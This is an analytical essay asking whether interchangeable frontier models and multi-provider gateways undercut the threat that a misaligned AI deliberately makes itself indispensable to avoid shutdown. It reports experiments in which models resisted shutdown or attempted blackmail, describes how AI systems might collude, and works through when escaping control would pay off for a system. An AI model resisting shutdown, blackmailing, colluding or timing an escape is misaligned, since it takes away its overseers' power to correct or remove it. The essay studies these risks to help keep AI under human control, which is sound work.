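# Substitutability of frontier AI models as an objection to deliberate entrenchment

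## The claim that an AI could make itself indispensable, and the objection to it

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, deliberate entrenchment means an AI system making itself hard to do without on purpose, so that people keep it running. The fear is that a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from what its developers and users intended, might become so useful and so much a part of daily operations that nobody would dare order it to shut down, even if it would never resist the order. One objection is that several companies sell frontier models, the most capable models of the day, and that these models are similar enough for a customer who stops trusting one to hand its work to another.

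Most of those customers never hold a copy of the model. The provider, the company that develops it, sells access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends text over the internet in a fixed format to a server where the model runs, and receives the answer the same way. A firm's software may do this thousands of times a day. For longer tasks, the firm adds a harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into a working agent. Much of the harness can stay in place when the firm switches models. Some firms use several competing models at the same time, which economists call multi-homing, and install a gateway, software that gives many models a common interface and can redirect requests between them.

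### The entrenchment claim

The claim has three premises and a conclusion. "Operators" here means the firms, agencies and individuals who use a system and could stop using it.

1. The system has aims that shutdown would frustrate.
2. The system can raise the cost of its own removal.
3. Operators will not pay that cost.
4. So the system stays in operation, even once its operators have reason to want it gone.

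The case for premise 1 is mostly theoretical. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of interruptibility and injunctions for AI agents, gives the standard reasoning that a system can pursue almost any objective better if it keeps running, so a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to preserve itself. The study also reports three theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which show that agents meeting some modest-looking conditions from decision theory will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed (or, perversely, to get it pressed), even when they must give something up to do so.

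Experimental support is thinner. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite this research as evidence that current systems will attempt blackmail to avoid shutdown under the right conditions. Schlatter and colleagues concluded from separate experiments that some leading systems may resist shutdown and that this resistance may be hard to eliminate. But when Google DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance vanished. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* therefore urges caution about drawing strong inferences from single studies.

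Even taken at face value, these results bear only indirectly on entrenchment. Blackmail can take an afternoon, but an AI would need months of good work to make itself indispensable, and the experiments don't show whether any current system plans that far ahead.

An early source for premise 2 is Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Developers train a model by searching over a vast number of policies, or ways of acting, and keeping the ones that score well. A policy that seeks influence would score well, because doing the assigned task well is a good way to get influence. Christiano does not claim to know how often training would find such policies, but he expects any it did find to gain influence at first by being useful and looking harmless. For example, they might earn money for their owners, or give sensible policy advice and so attract more requests for it. Society could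 then become unable to recover if many automated systems failed together, and reducing its reliance on them might be very expensive. Christiano uses "influence" to mean more than persuasion, and in the comments under the post he counts control of the military as a central example.

His story is about a whole population of systems, and it can come true without any one of them being irreplaceable. He also says competition can stop influence-seeking patterns from dominating a larger system. Both points matter for the objection, which is strongest against a single system and depends on competition.

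Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, argues from natural selection that AI systems could become hard to remove without planning to. If one system is simple to deactivate and another is so embedded in daily operations that deactivating it is a nuisance, people will switch off the first more readily. The second survives, and later systems inherit more from it. Over many rounds, this process would favour systems that are hard to remove. Hendrycks also expects some agents to entrench themselves knowingly, by working their way into power grids, financial systems and users' personal lives. Only this part of his argument concerns deliberate entrenchment.

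In his account, competition instead pushes firms and militaries to delegate more and more to AI and check it less and less so they can keep up with their rivals, which gives the awkward systems their opportunity. I think the two accounts are compatible because they concern different kinds of competition. Rivalry between AI systems can restrain one that seeks influence, while rivalry between the firms that use AI pushes those firms to depend on it.

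Work on why people fail to use the controls they have supports Premise 3. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from accident analysis to AI, describes controllers who recognise that they should take a system offline but do not. An organisation may need the system for its revenue or competitive position, or critical services may run on it. Powerful investors may resist anything that limits their returns, and decision-makers who have staked their reputations on a project may be slow to admit that it has gone wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the case of an organisation that keeps its authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Ordinary commerce could produce this dependence even if the AI did nothing to foster it.

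But premise 3, as worded above, is too absolute. People do accept large losses to escape larger dangers, so it matters how large the loss is and how sure operators are of the danger.

### Dependence among the obstacles to shutdown

Dependence is only one reason why a system might be hard to switch off. Oliver Sourbut, in *Can't we just unplug it?*, lists six properties that can each make a system hard to unplug:

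- Rapidity: the system gains power faster than people can react.
- Imperceptibility: people fail to notice its growing power or its harmful ends in time.
- Robustness: the system has no single point of failure, so stopping one part does not stop the whole.
- Dependence: people benefit from its continued operation despite the harm it does.
- Defence: the system can act against those who try to disable it, or deter them from trying.
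- Expansionism: the system replicates, spreads or grows, which tends to bring the other properties with it.

Sourbut compares dependence on an AI system to dependence on a bank that is "too big to fail". Other valuable things rely on the bank, and its collapse would damage them. This kind of dependence makes removing the system less attractive, and it also creates opponents of removal, because each of those valuable things belongs to somebody. A decision that "we" should unplug the system may then fail because people disagree about who "we" are.

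A replacement that keeps the service going would weaken both obstacles, since fewer people would lose anything or have reason to object. It may do less about emotional dependence, which Sourbut expects to matter perhaps as much as economic dependence. Someone attached to a particular AI companion may not accept another model as the same companion, however well it performs.

### What the objection denies

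The objection depends on substitutability, the extent to which another model can do the same work at similar quality, cost and speed. Suppose a system handles a firm's accounts, customer service and software maintenance. The firm would lose a great deal if that work stopped, but if a rival model can take over within days, removing the system does not stop the work. The firm loses only the difference between the two models plus the trouble of changing.

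The objection is that premise 2 is false, at least for a single system. Working well makes a system valuable, but does not by itself make removing it damaging. Premise 3 may still be true, because operators would refuse to remove a system if doing so would be ruinous, but removing a single system would not be.

Someone can raise the objection while fully accepting premise 1 and agreeing that the system would entrench itself if it could. The objection also does not address rapidity, imperceptibility or the other obstacles on Sourbut's list. Being able to switch to a rival model through a gateway helps operators little if they have not noticed that anything is wrong, or if the system has already copied itself to other machines.

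### Five things that could become entrenched

So far, "the system" has meant several things. At least five need to be distinguished, because a replacement for one may not replace another.

| Unit | What it is | What could take its place |
|---|---|---|
| Running instance | One copy of a model at work on a conversation or task | Another copy of the same model |
| Model version | One fixed set of weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training | An earlier or later version, or a rival's model |
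| Model family | Successive models from one developer that share training data, methods or weights, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini | A rival's family |
| Provider | The company that develops a model and sells access to it | Another provider |
| Frontier models as a group | All the most capable models together, whoever makes them | Weaker models, older software or human staff |

A running instance is the easiest to replace, since the provider can start another copy from the same weights. Replacement gets harder further down the table, and if all frontier models were removed, there would be no frontier model left to replace them. An operator who replaces one version with the next from the same developer is still using the same model family. Whether that counts as getting rid of "the AI" depends on which unit has the aims described in premise 1.

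Arbel and colleagues show that it can be unclear what counts as a single AI. In their hypothetical case, set in 2030, a Claude agent asked to improve a home internet connection makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7 and works alongside a cluster of small Qwen agents. Months later, investigators want to know which AI authorised the use of a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies might count as one agent or as eighteen, and the models from other companies might or might not belong to the same agent. They conclude that an AI's goals are not reliably tied to a single model, instance or conversation thread. Copies may share a goal, compete, or do some of both.

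*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that assessments should often cover the complete deployed system, which includes the model, its controller, memory, tools, credentials and environment. A firm can replace the model and leave the rest of the system, the harness, running. That makes the swap easier, and much of what the staff think of as "the AI" stays in place.

### Removal loss for a single system

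Removal loss puts a number on the dispute over premise 2. It is what users lose by removing a system, once the best available replacement is in place and they have paid for the changeover. For a single system it has three parts: the output lost during the changeover, the gap in quality afterwards, and the one-off switching cost of moving the work across, leaving out any lost output already counted. In symbols:

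removal loss = *t*(*a* − *c*) + (*T* − *t*)(*a* − *b*) + *S*

Here *T* is the whole period in weeks and *t* is the length of the changeover. The old model produces *a* per week, the replacement produces *b*, and output during the changeover is *c*. *S* is the switching cost.

Suppose a firm switches from model A, which yields 100 a week, to model B, which yields 97. The changeover takes two weeks at half the usual output, so the firm loses 100. Over the remaining 50 weeks of the year it loses 3 a week, or 150. Migration (rewriting prompts, testing, retraining staff) costs another 50. The total is 300, or three weeks of model A's output, out of the 5,200 that model A would have yielded that year.

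If no replacement exists and the work stops, the loss is the full 5,200, more than seventeen times as much. If human staff could produce 40 a week, the loss would be 60 a week, or 3,120 over the year. Model A is equally useful in all these cases, and the losses differ only because the alternatives do.

The formula also shows what a system would have to change to entrench itself. Doubling its output to 200 a week achieves little if its rival improves in proportion, to 194. With the changeover again at half output, the loss is 200 + 300 + 50 = 550, which is less than three weeks of the new output. If the rival stays at 97, the loss is 5,400. A slower changeover also raises the loss. With the original figures, a changeover that takes 26 weeks instead of two, still at half output, brings the loss to 1,428, about fourteen weeks' output, even though model B is nearly as good as model A.

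These figures also affect premise 3, because an operator has reason to remove a system when the expected harm this prevents exceeds the removal loss. Suppose model A might do damage worth 10,000 during the year if it stays in place, and model B carries no such risk. If the removal loss is 300, removal is worthwhile once the chance of that damage exceeds 3 per cent. If the loss is 5,200, the chance must exceed 52 per cent, and operators acting on an early warning sign will seldom be that sure. If B instead shares some of A's faults, switching prevents less harm, and the operator needs stronger grounds for accepting even the loss of 300.

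## The case that interchangeable models leave no system indispensable

Most people who consider AI models interchangeable write about business, asking which companies will make money from AI and whether they will keep their customers. A few writers on AI safety have reached a related view by asking how people could use powerful systems they do not trust.

### Models as commodities

Volodymyr Kaminovskyy, head of Lionwood Software, calls large language models a commodity, a product such as wheat or copper that buyers regard as much the same whoever sells it. Clark's *The End of LLM Loyalty* quotes him as saying that standard APIs have made the technical cost of switching "insignificant", which leaves customers free to choose on price and performance. Ksenia Kobryn, who runs Symphony Solutions, tells Clark that the lasting advantage is moving to a firm's own data and the software that coordinates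 its models. These are the opinions of software executives, and Clark gives no measurements of switching costs.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares how share prices moved when two Chinese developers released models close to the frontier, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Around Kimi K3's release, shares in Zhipu AI fell 35.1 per cent and shares in MiniMax 17.1 per cent. Both firms compete with Moonshot in selling models and have few other businesses. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, lost 0.7 and 1.3 per cent. Taboga takes this as a sign that investors saw Kimi K3 as one more credible supplier at existing prices. He warns that other news moved markets on the same days, so the figures cannot show what the release caused.

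Clark and Taboga both write about market power, a seller's ability to charge more because its customers cannot easily leave, and neither discusses shutting down a dangerous system. Their point partly applies to safety, because a customer who can leave over price can use the same software and contracts to leave over safety. But a customer switching to save money can move slowly and go back if the new model disappoints, while one leaving a dangerous model may have to switch at once, at the same time as everyone else. The customer saving money also has little reason to check whether the new model shares hidden faults with the old one.

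### Drexler's competing systems

K. Eric Drexler contributed most to the safety version. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, and argues that it need not be a single agent with a mind of its own. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* divides a large project into four kinds of work. Competing models propose plans and criticise one another's. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents then carry it out in small steps, competing to deliver on time and within budget, while other systems monitor progress and report to people.

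Drexler designed this arrangement to get honest answers from untrusted systems, so applying it to entrenchment takes some adaptation. It would make entrenchment harder in two ways. First, competitors for each task are already at work, so a replacement is available. Second, Drexler expects designers to apply fixed models to a series of separate problems, with no memory of earlier ones, and a system without that memory cannot spend months making a customer dependent on it. But it could still make itself harder to remove by always writing software that only it could maintain.

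A familiar objection, which Drexler sets out himself, is that very capable systems would collude and defeat any checks between them. His answer is that collusion depends on conditions that designers can control. It is easier when:

- there are few systems;
- it can succeed even if some of them refuse to join;
- the systems resemble one another, for example in their histories and objectives;
- they can communicate freely;
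- they deal with one another repeatedly and can observe one another's actions;
- all of them know that these conditions hold.

Drexler argues that ordinary good engineering tends to make collusion harder by reversing the conditions that favor it. Builders want varied proposals, independent critics and few unnecessary connections between components.

Drexler's argument is about what people could build, and he offers no experiment. The present market matches his design only partly. Few companies develop frontier models, and a firm that gives one general-purpose agent a lasting memory and access to all its software has abandoned much of the design. In his 2019 report, Drexler describes the services approach as easing the problem of controlling highly general AI agents without solving it. He also argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, whereas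 Hendrycks expects it to push firms into delegating more and more. If Hendrycks is right, firms may give up Drexler's safeguards under commercial pressure even though they could have kept them.

### A rival limits the loss

The first argument for the objection is that an available rival model limits the removal loss. A system trying to become indispensable can improve its own work, but it cannot stop rival developers from improving their models.

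Suppose model A yields 100 units of output a week and its best rival yields 90. If no rival catches up, a customer who leaves model A loses 520 units over a year because of the difference in quality. If the rival's developer closes the gap after seven weeks, the customer loses 70, less than one week of model A's output. In both cases, the customer also bears the changeover and the switching cost. Being much better than every competitor would therefore give model A some protection, but only while the lead lasts.

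Leading AI models have usually been overtaken quickly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held the lead, for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the jumps between leaders have become smaller and more frequent.

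Some of this turnover doesn't help a customer who wants to leave a provider. At least three times, one OpenAI model took the lead from another: o1 from o1-mini, GPT-5 from o3-pro, and GPT-5 Pro from GPT-5. Epoch also counts any increase in the estimated score, however small, as a change of leader.

The gap between the best models of different companies is more informative. In Epoch's table from the summer of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely. ProPakistani, a news site, reported the opposite order, with Fable 5 ahead by one point. Epoch's estimates shift slightly whenever it recalculates the index, so the order of two models this close can change without a new release. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 154.6. A customer leaving OpenAI could therefore find a model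 with nearly the same score at Anthropic, but one who had lost confidence in both companies would have had to accept a model that scored about six points lower.

Customers can also switch to open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, and the developer cannot recall copies that customers already hold. Epoch AI measured how far these models trailed the frontier between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score. The average gap was 8 points.

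Epoch warns that these figures may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and calculates that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

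Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish, ranked third on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis in July 2026. Taboga reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days later and took first place. Both events gave customers better replacements to choose from.

### What replacement costs

A replacement also has to be affordable, and DeepSeek R1 is a striking example of one that is. Taboga judges it broadly equal to OpenAI's o1 in mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. The comparison is inexact because o1-preview was an earlier version of o1, but no plausible difference in quality between the two would explain most of the price gap.

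Kimi K3 brought no such fall. Prices per token can also mislead, because some models use many more tokens to reach an answer. Taboga therefore gives the cost of running each model through the whole Artificial Analysis test suite, along with the model's speed.

| Model | Cost of running the test suite | Output tokens per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | $5,631 | 73.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,753 | 57.6 |
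| GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,443 | 68.7 |
| Kimi K3 | $2,437 | 32.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | $712 | 176.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | $640 | 52.0 |

A firm that moved from Opus 4.8 to Kimi K3 would have paid 35 per cent less for a model with a comparable score, but waited longer for answers. GLM-5.2 was faster than Fable 5 and cost about an eighth as much to run, but it was less capable. For work that the cheaper model does well enough, the saving might exceed the switching cost, which would make the removal loss negative. Some firms have already switched to save money. The startup Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

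Price cuts make it easier to leave one supplier, but they may also lead firms to hand more of their work to AI overall, which is less helpful to the objection. Taboga notes that cheaper tokens led customers to use more of them.

### Buyers who pay to keep alternatives

The second argument is that customers have their own reasons to avoid dependence. Eric Turney of The Monterey Company tells Clark that using several models lowers the risk of getting stuck if a provider changes its prices, quality or policies. Clark recommends that firms keep prompts portable, record where their software relies on a particular model, and test several providers, all of which costs money before anything has gone wrong.

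Staying ready to switch can still be worth the money. In the earlier example, the removal loss was 300 with a two-week changeover and 1,428 with a 26-week one. Suppose a firm could stay ready for the quick changeover by spending 1 a week, or 52 a year, on testing model B. The spending would save 1,128 if the firm had to switch, perhaps because of a price rise or a long outage, so it would pay for itself if the chance of a switch within the year exceeded about 5 per cent.

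This may be the most useful part of the objection for safety, because it doesn't require anyone to suspect a model of misalignment. A customer who prepares to switch models in case prices rise is also partly prepared to replace a dangerous one.

The preparation has gaps, however. A firm that uses one model for coding, another for summaries and a third for customer support is multi-homing, but it has no backup for any of those jobs unless it has tested the other models on them. Buyers also insure mainly against their own losses, so if a misaligned model would mostly harm outsiders, they will spend less on alternatives than the wider danger warrants. Providers also have a commercial interest in making it harder for customers to leave.

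### Short service lives

The third argument is that a model version is replaced too soon to make itself indispensable. Release dates give this some support. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 on 28 May, at intervals of 73, 70 and 42 days. If customers adopt each new version promptly, each has only a couple of months to build up their dependence.

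But a release date marks when a successor arrives, and customers can stay with the older version while its provider still offers it. The seven-week median measures time in the lead, and a model that has lost the lead may still do its job well. Supporting the argument would require figures on how long businesses keep a version in important work, and those periods could be much longer.

Rapid replacement could also make a misaligned system act sooner. Suppose an immediate attempt to escape its developers' control would have a 2 per cent chance of success, and an attempt after a year of entrenchment would have a 20 per cent chance. Waiting is then better for the system only if it has more than a 10 per cent chance of staying in service for that year. If that chance is 50 per cent, waiting gives it a 10 per cent chance of success overall, but if it is 5 per cent, waiting gives it only 1 per cent,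 which is worse than acting immediately.

Defenders of the objection can answer that a hurried escape is a different risk from slow entrenchment, because it relies on weak security or poor monitoring and can succeed even if no customer would miss the system. That answer is sound, but it limits the third argument to slow entrenchment. Short service lives make slow entrenchment by any one version less likely, but they may make a sudden escape attempt more likely. Whether they reduce the overall risk depends on how reliably developers can detect and stop such attempts. The argument also assumes that a version aims only at its own survival. If it would accept a successor inheriting its position, two months may be enough time for it to contribute to entrenchment.

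Under Hendrycks's account of selection, frequent replacement also favors systems that are hard to remove, because each new release gives customers another chance to drop the ones that are easy to remove.

### Equal scores and equal usefulness

Much of the evidence for substitutability consists of benchmark scores that average over many kinds of work. Suppose model A scores 90 on drafting contracts and 60 on writing software, and model B scores 60 and 90. Both average 75. If a law firm replaces A with B, its score on drafting contracts falls by a third, while a software company that makes the same switch sees its score on writing software rise by half. Similar averages therefore don't establish that a particular customer could switch models without losing performance.

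Taboga calls models with similar scores "imperfect substitutes". They may accept different inputs, such as images or speech, and they differ in style, caution and readiness to make assumptions. A terse model may suit programmers but annoy members of the public who want help. Speed matters too, as the wait for Kimi K3 shows. Customers also buy the tools, support and contractual guarantees that come with a model, and a rival with an equally good model may not match these.

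Long tasks can hide a larger difference. Some developers train models partly on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Taboga explains why the copy may do well on short tests and badly on long jobs. Let ε be the chance at each step that the copy departs from what the original would have done. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure over *T* steps is

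1 − (1 − ε)^*T*

which is close to ε*T* when ε*T* is small. With ε at 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 1 per cent over 10 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000. Some departures will be harmless. But a copy that has seen only the original's successful path has had little practice in recovering from its own mistakes, whereas a model trained by trial and error has met its mistakes and learned from them. How much this matters for models now on sale is uncertain, since developers seldom disclose how far they rely on distillation.

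The benchmark evidence is still useful, because a customer choosing among near-equal models is better off than one choosing among models 30 points apart. But the quality term in the removal-loss formula concerns one customer's work, and the customer can learn its size only by testing the replacement on that work.

### Four conditions for the objection

The objection succeeds against a particular system only if four things are all true. If each were true in 90 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all four would be true in about 66 per cent.

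1. Swaps work. The replacement must do the same job at similar quality and speed, and its provider must be able to serve the new customers. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions.
2. Swaps are affordable. The removal loss must be smaller than the expected harm that removal would prevent. A large firm that has tested its alternatives may meet this condition when a small clinic with no technical staff does not.
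3. The replacement is independent. It must not share the fault that made the first model dangerous, or work with that model towards the same end. Drexler's list suggests looking for common histories and objectives, which a comparison of benchmark scores would not reveal.
4. Someone is willing to swap. A person with the authority to order the change must recognise the danger and act on it, even if colleagues object or an early warning turns out to be false.

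## How requests are routed and one model is swapped for another

A firm can replace a model quickly only if its software can send the same requests to another one. In the simplest arrangement, the application contains one provider's address and one model's name, and a programmer has to edit the code to change either. A gateway moves the choice of provider and model out of the application, so changing one setting may redirect every request.

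### The path of a request

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to handle claims, and a customer sends in a photograph of a dented car.

1. The application assembles a request. It contains standing instructions, the conversation so far, the photograph, and descriptions of the tools the model may use, such as a search of the policy database. Instead of naming a model, it may carry a label that the insurer made up, such as "claims-assistant".
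2. The gateway checks that the application may make this request and has not overspent its budget.
3. The router, which is the rule or trained component that decides which model answers, picks a model for that label.
4. The gateway rewrites the request in the format that the model's provider expects, adds the insurer's access key and sends it.
5. The provider runs the model and returns an answer or a tool call, which asks the harness to run one of the tools. The harness runs the search and sends the result back in a new request, so one claim may travel this path dozens of times.
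6. The gateway logs which model answered, how long it took and how many tokens it used.

In the practitioner's guide *Why Enterprises Need a Multi-Model AI Strategy*, Waehner values this layer partly because it keeps a single audit trail across all providers. If a firm begins to distrust a model, staff can use the trail to see which claims the model handled. If the firm also keeps the text of past requests, they can try those requests on a replacement.

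OpenRouter is a shared gateway that sells access to many companies' models through one interface. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen et al., 2026) reports that its weekly volume rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. Much of that growth comes from agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots, so it is weak evidence of how often customers change models.

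### What the standards cover

Most providers accept requests in a similar form, with a model name, a list of messages labelled by who wrote them, and a list of tools. Others copy OpenAI's version. The IETF's *Multi-Provider Inference API* (2026), a draft, not an adopted standard, treats OpenAI's Responses API as a de facto standard and adds optional features for failover, which automatically redirects requests to a backup. OpenAI has also released Open Responses, an open specification based on the same API. According to InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* (2026), the specification is meant to let developers switch between proprietary and open-source models without rewriting their integration code.

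The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connection between the harness and its tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The harness requests a list of tool names and descriptions from a tool server and passes it to the model. When the model calls a tool, the harness sends the server the tool's name and the model's arguments. The insurer can therefore change the model without changing its policy search.

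The version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on 28 July makes it somewhat easier to route requests and swap models. Earlier versions grouped calls into a session, but each request is now independent. A tool that needs to keep information between calls can issue a reference for the model to pass back. Because the reference appears in the conversation, a replacement model could read it and continue the work. Requests also include the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or block a tool without reading the rest of the message.

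These standards specify the format of messages, but not how a model responds to them. Given the same list of tools, two models can choose different ones, or one can call a tool three times where the other calls it once. They can also refuse different requests. For example, the insurer's new model might decline to describe injuries in accident photographs.

Even the form does not carry over completely. A developer whose software uses OpenAI's toolkit can try Claude by changing the address, the access key and the model name. But Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists many features that this shortcut loses:

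- Claude may return tool arguments that do not match the required structure, because the compatibility layer ignores the setting that enforces it.
- Several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, reject requests that force the model to call a tool.
- Requests containing audio or files fail.
- Instructions that the developer placed partway through a conversation move to the beginning.
- The field that OpenAI's format reserves for refusals is always empty, so software that looks there would miss them.

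The compatibility layer ignores most unsupported settings without returning an error that would alert the developer. The software therefore appears to work, and someone may discover the missing safeguard only when a malformed claim number reaches the payments system. Some gateways also drop settings silently. Bifrost drops several when it passes a request to Anthropic, including the one that developers use to make answers more repeatable. Anthropic's own interface supports some of the features lost through the compatibility layer, including the enforced structure, but the firm must write code for it.

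### Memory and caching

A firm that holds the whole transcript of a conversation can easily move it, because the gateway can send the transcript to the new model, which continues from the last message. This is harder when the provider holds part of the conversation. Open Responses' *Specification* lets an application send only its newest message, along with a reference to an earlier response that the provider has stored. Another provider cannot look up that reference, so the application must rebuild the full history. Providers may also return a model's reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer can send back but cannot read. A replacement model would then have the earlier model's output but not the encrypted reasoning behind it.

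Caching gives a firm another reason to stay with one model during a long task. An agent resends its growing history at every step, and providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. If the history costs 50 to process from scratch and 5 from the cache, switching models adds 45 to the cost of the next step, because the new provider has nothing stored. That is a small one-off cost for a firm leaving a dangerous model, but a router that changed models at every step would pay it repeatedly.

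Cache settings also differ between providers. Claude customers can ask for a cache that lasts an hour, but the gateway LiteLLM removes that instruction by default when forwarding requests to services that might reject it. LiteLLM's *Prompt Caching* page also shows that only Anthropic's usage records count the tokens written to a cache, which Anthropic charges for. A firm comparing its bills before and after a swap has to account for these differences.

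### Fixed rules and failover

The simplest router is a hand-written list that sends, say, contracts to one model and summaries to another. Such lists can save a lot of money. Waehner describes a trial in which the software company Cursor had four combinations of models rebuild a database program from its manual. All four eventually passed every test. The cheapest, which used a frontier model to plan and a low-cost one to do most of the work, cost $1,339, while a single frontier model doing both jobs cost $10,565. Cursor has an interest in the result because it sells a router, but the outcome could at least be checked.

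A failover list names a backup for each model, and the gateway sends the request to the backup when the first model does not respond. In another of Waehner's examples, the workplace messaging company Slack relied on Amazon's cloud for three years before adding Google's as a full second source of models, with automatic failover between them.

The gateway has to distinguish between kinds of failure, because switching to a backup model doesn't fix all of them. Open Responses separates provider errors from badly formed requests and exceeded customer limits. A backup can help with a broken server or an exhausted limit, but a badly formed request will probably fail there too. With agents, a model may have approved a payment just before the connection dropped. If the gateway then hands the whole task to the backup, the insurer could pay the same claim twice. To prevent this, the harness needs to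 keep its own record of completed actions and check it before acting again.

Failover also responds only to faults that software can detect. A server that stops answering triggers it within seconds, but a model that answers promptly while subtly favouring its own continued use does not. In that case, failover still provides a tested route to another model, but someone has to notice the problem and order the switch.

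### Cascades

A cascade tries a cheap model first and pays for a strong one only if the cheap answer fails some check. FrugalGPT, an early system of this kind, passed requests from smaller models to larger ones. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 per request, the strong one costs 10, and the check accepts 70 per cent of the cheap answers. Every request pays for the cheap model and 30 per cent also pay for the strong one, so the expected cost is

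1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4

This is 60 per cent less than sending everything to the strong model. The saving disappears if the check accepts only 10 per cent of the cheap model's answers, since the cost is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The check may also add to the cost, and customers whose first answer fails it must wait for two models.

Quality depends on how well the check catches the weaker model's mistakes. If the check accepts 70 per cent of answers and one in ten of those is wrong, 7 per cent of all customers get a wrong answer without their request reaching the strong model.

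A cascade also changes the removal loss for the strong model. If its provider becomes unacceptable and the best rival charges 12, a firm that sent everything to the strong model pays 2 more per request. A firm with the cascade pays an average of 0.6 more, because only 30 per cent of its requests go to the strong model. But the cheap model could not handle those requests, so losing the strong model with no replacement would stop the firm's most difficult work.

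### Trained routers

A trained router tries to predict which model will do well before any of them answers. In its basic form, it estimates each model's chance of success and chooses the stronger model when that model's predicted advantage exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 20 percentage points, a question goes to the cheap model if the strong one has a 95 per cent chance of success and the cheap one 90 per cent, but to the strong model if the chances are 80 and 40 per cent. Raising the threshold saves money but results in fewer correct answers. RouteLLM, an early example, was trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

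*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a router that always chose correctly would make 54 per cent fewer errors than the best single model, or match that model's quality at 85 per cent lower cost. Actual routers achieve much less. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routing methods on 13 leading models from eight providers, with GPT-5, the best single model in the set, as the baseline. The best methods raised average accuracy by up to 4 per cent, or cut costs by up to 31.7 per cent without losing accuracy. FrugalGPT had difficulty cutting costs without performing worse than GPT-5. OpenRouter's automatic router scored 24.7 per cent lower than GPT-5, although the comparison is not exact because it chose from its own list of models.

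Better routing methods may not improve results much. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), six routers scored between 0.664 and 0.675 on one benchmark when cost was ignored. Li and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that successful routers mostly learn which model is good at each broad category, such as mathematics, and miss the exceptions. Their separate test with 20 small models included questions that at most three of the models answered correctly. Two of the leading routers got only about 24 per cent of these right.

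Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions, covering work such as coding, mathematics and office tasks. They compared each router with choosing at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in whatever proportion made the average cost the same. Every router was less accurate than the random choice, by 1 to 10.5 percentage points, and the difference was small enough to be chance for only one of them.

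Random choice did so well because the two models were well chosen. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored only 1.6 points below Opus 5 and cost 96 per cent less. Most of the commercial routers spread questions across more models, including some that were worse value for money. Even a router with perfect information about the difficulty of every question would have gained at most one point from having more than two models to choose from.

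Many of the routers also took little account of how hard a question was, and Wang and colleagues blame the usual way of scoring them. Suppose a strong model has a 73 per cent chance of answering a middling question correctly and a weak model has a 27 per cent chance. Under the standard statistical model they use, a much harder question might reduce those chances to 5 and 1 per cent. Paying for the strong model then adds 46 percentage points on the middling question but only 4 on the hard one. Scoring routers on accuracy per dollar therefore gives them little credit for sending the hardest questions to the best model. Wang and colleagues think users would still want those questions sent there, but acknowledge this is a judgement.

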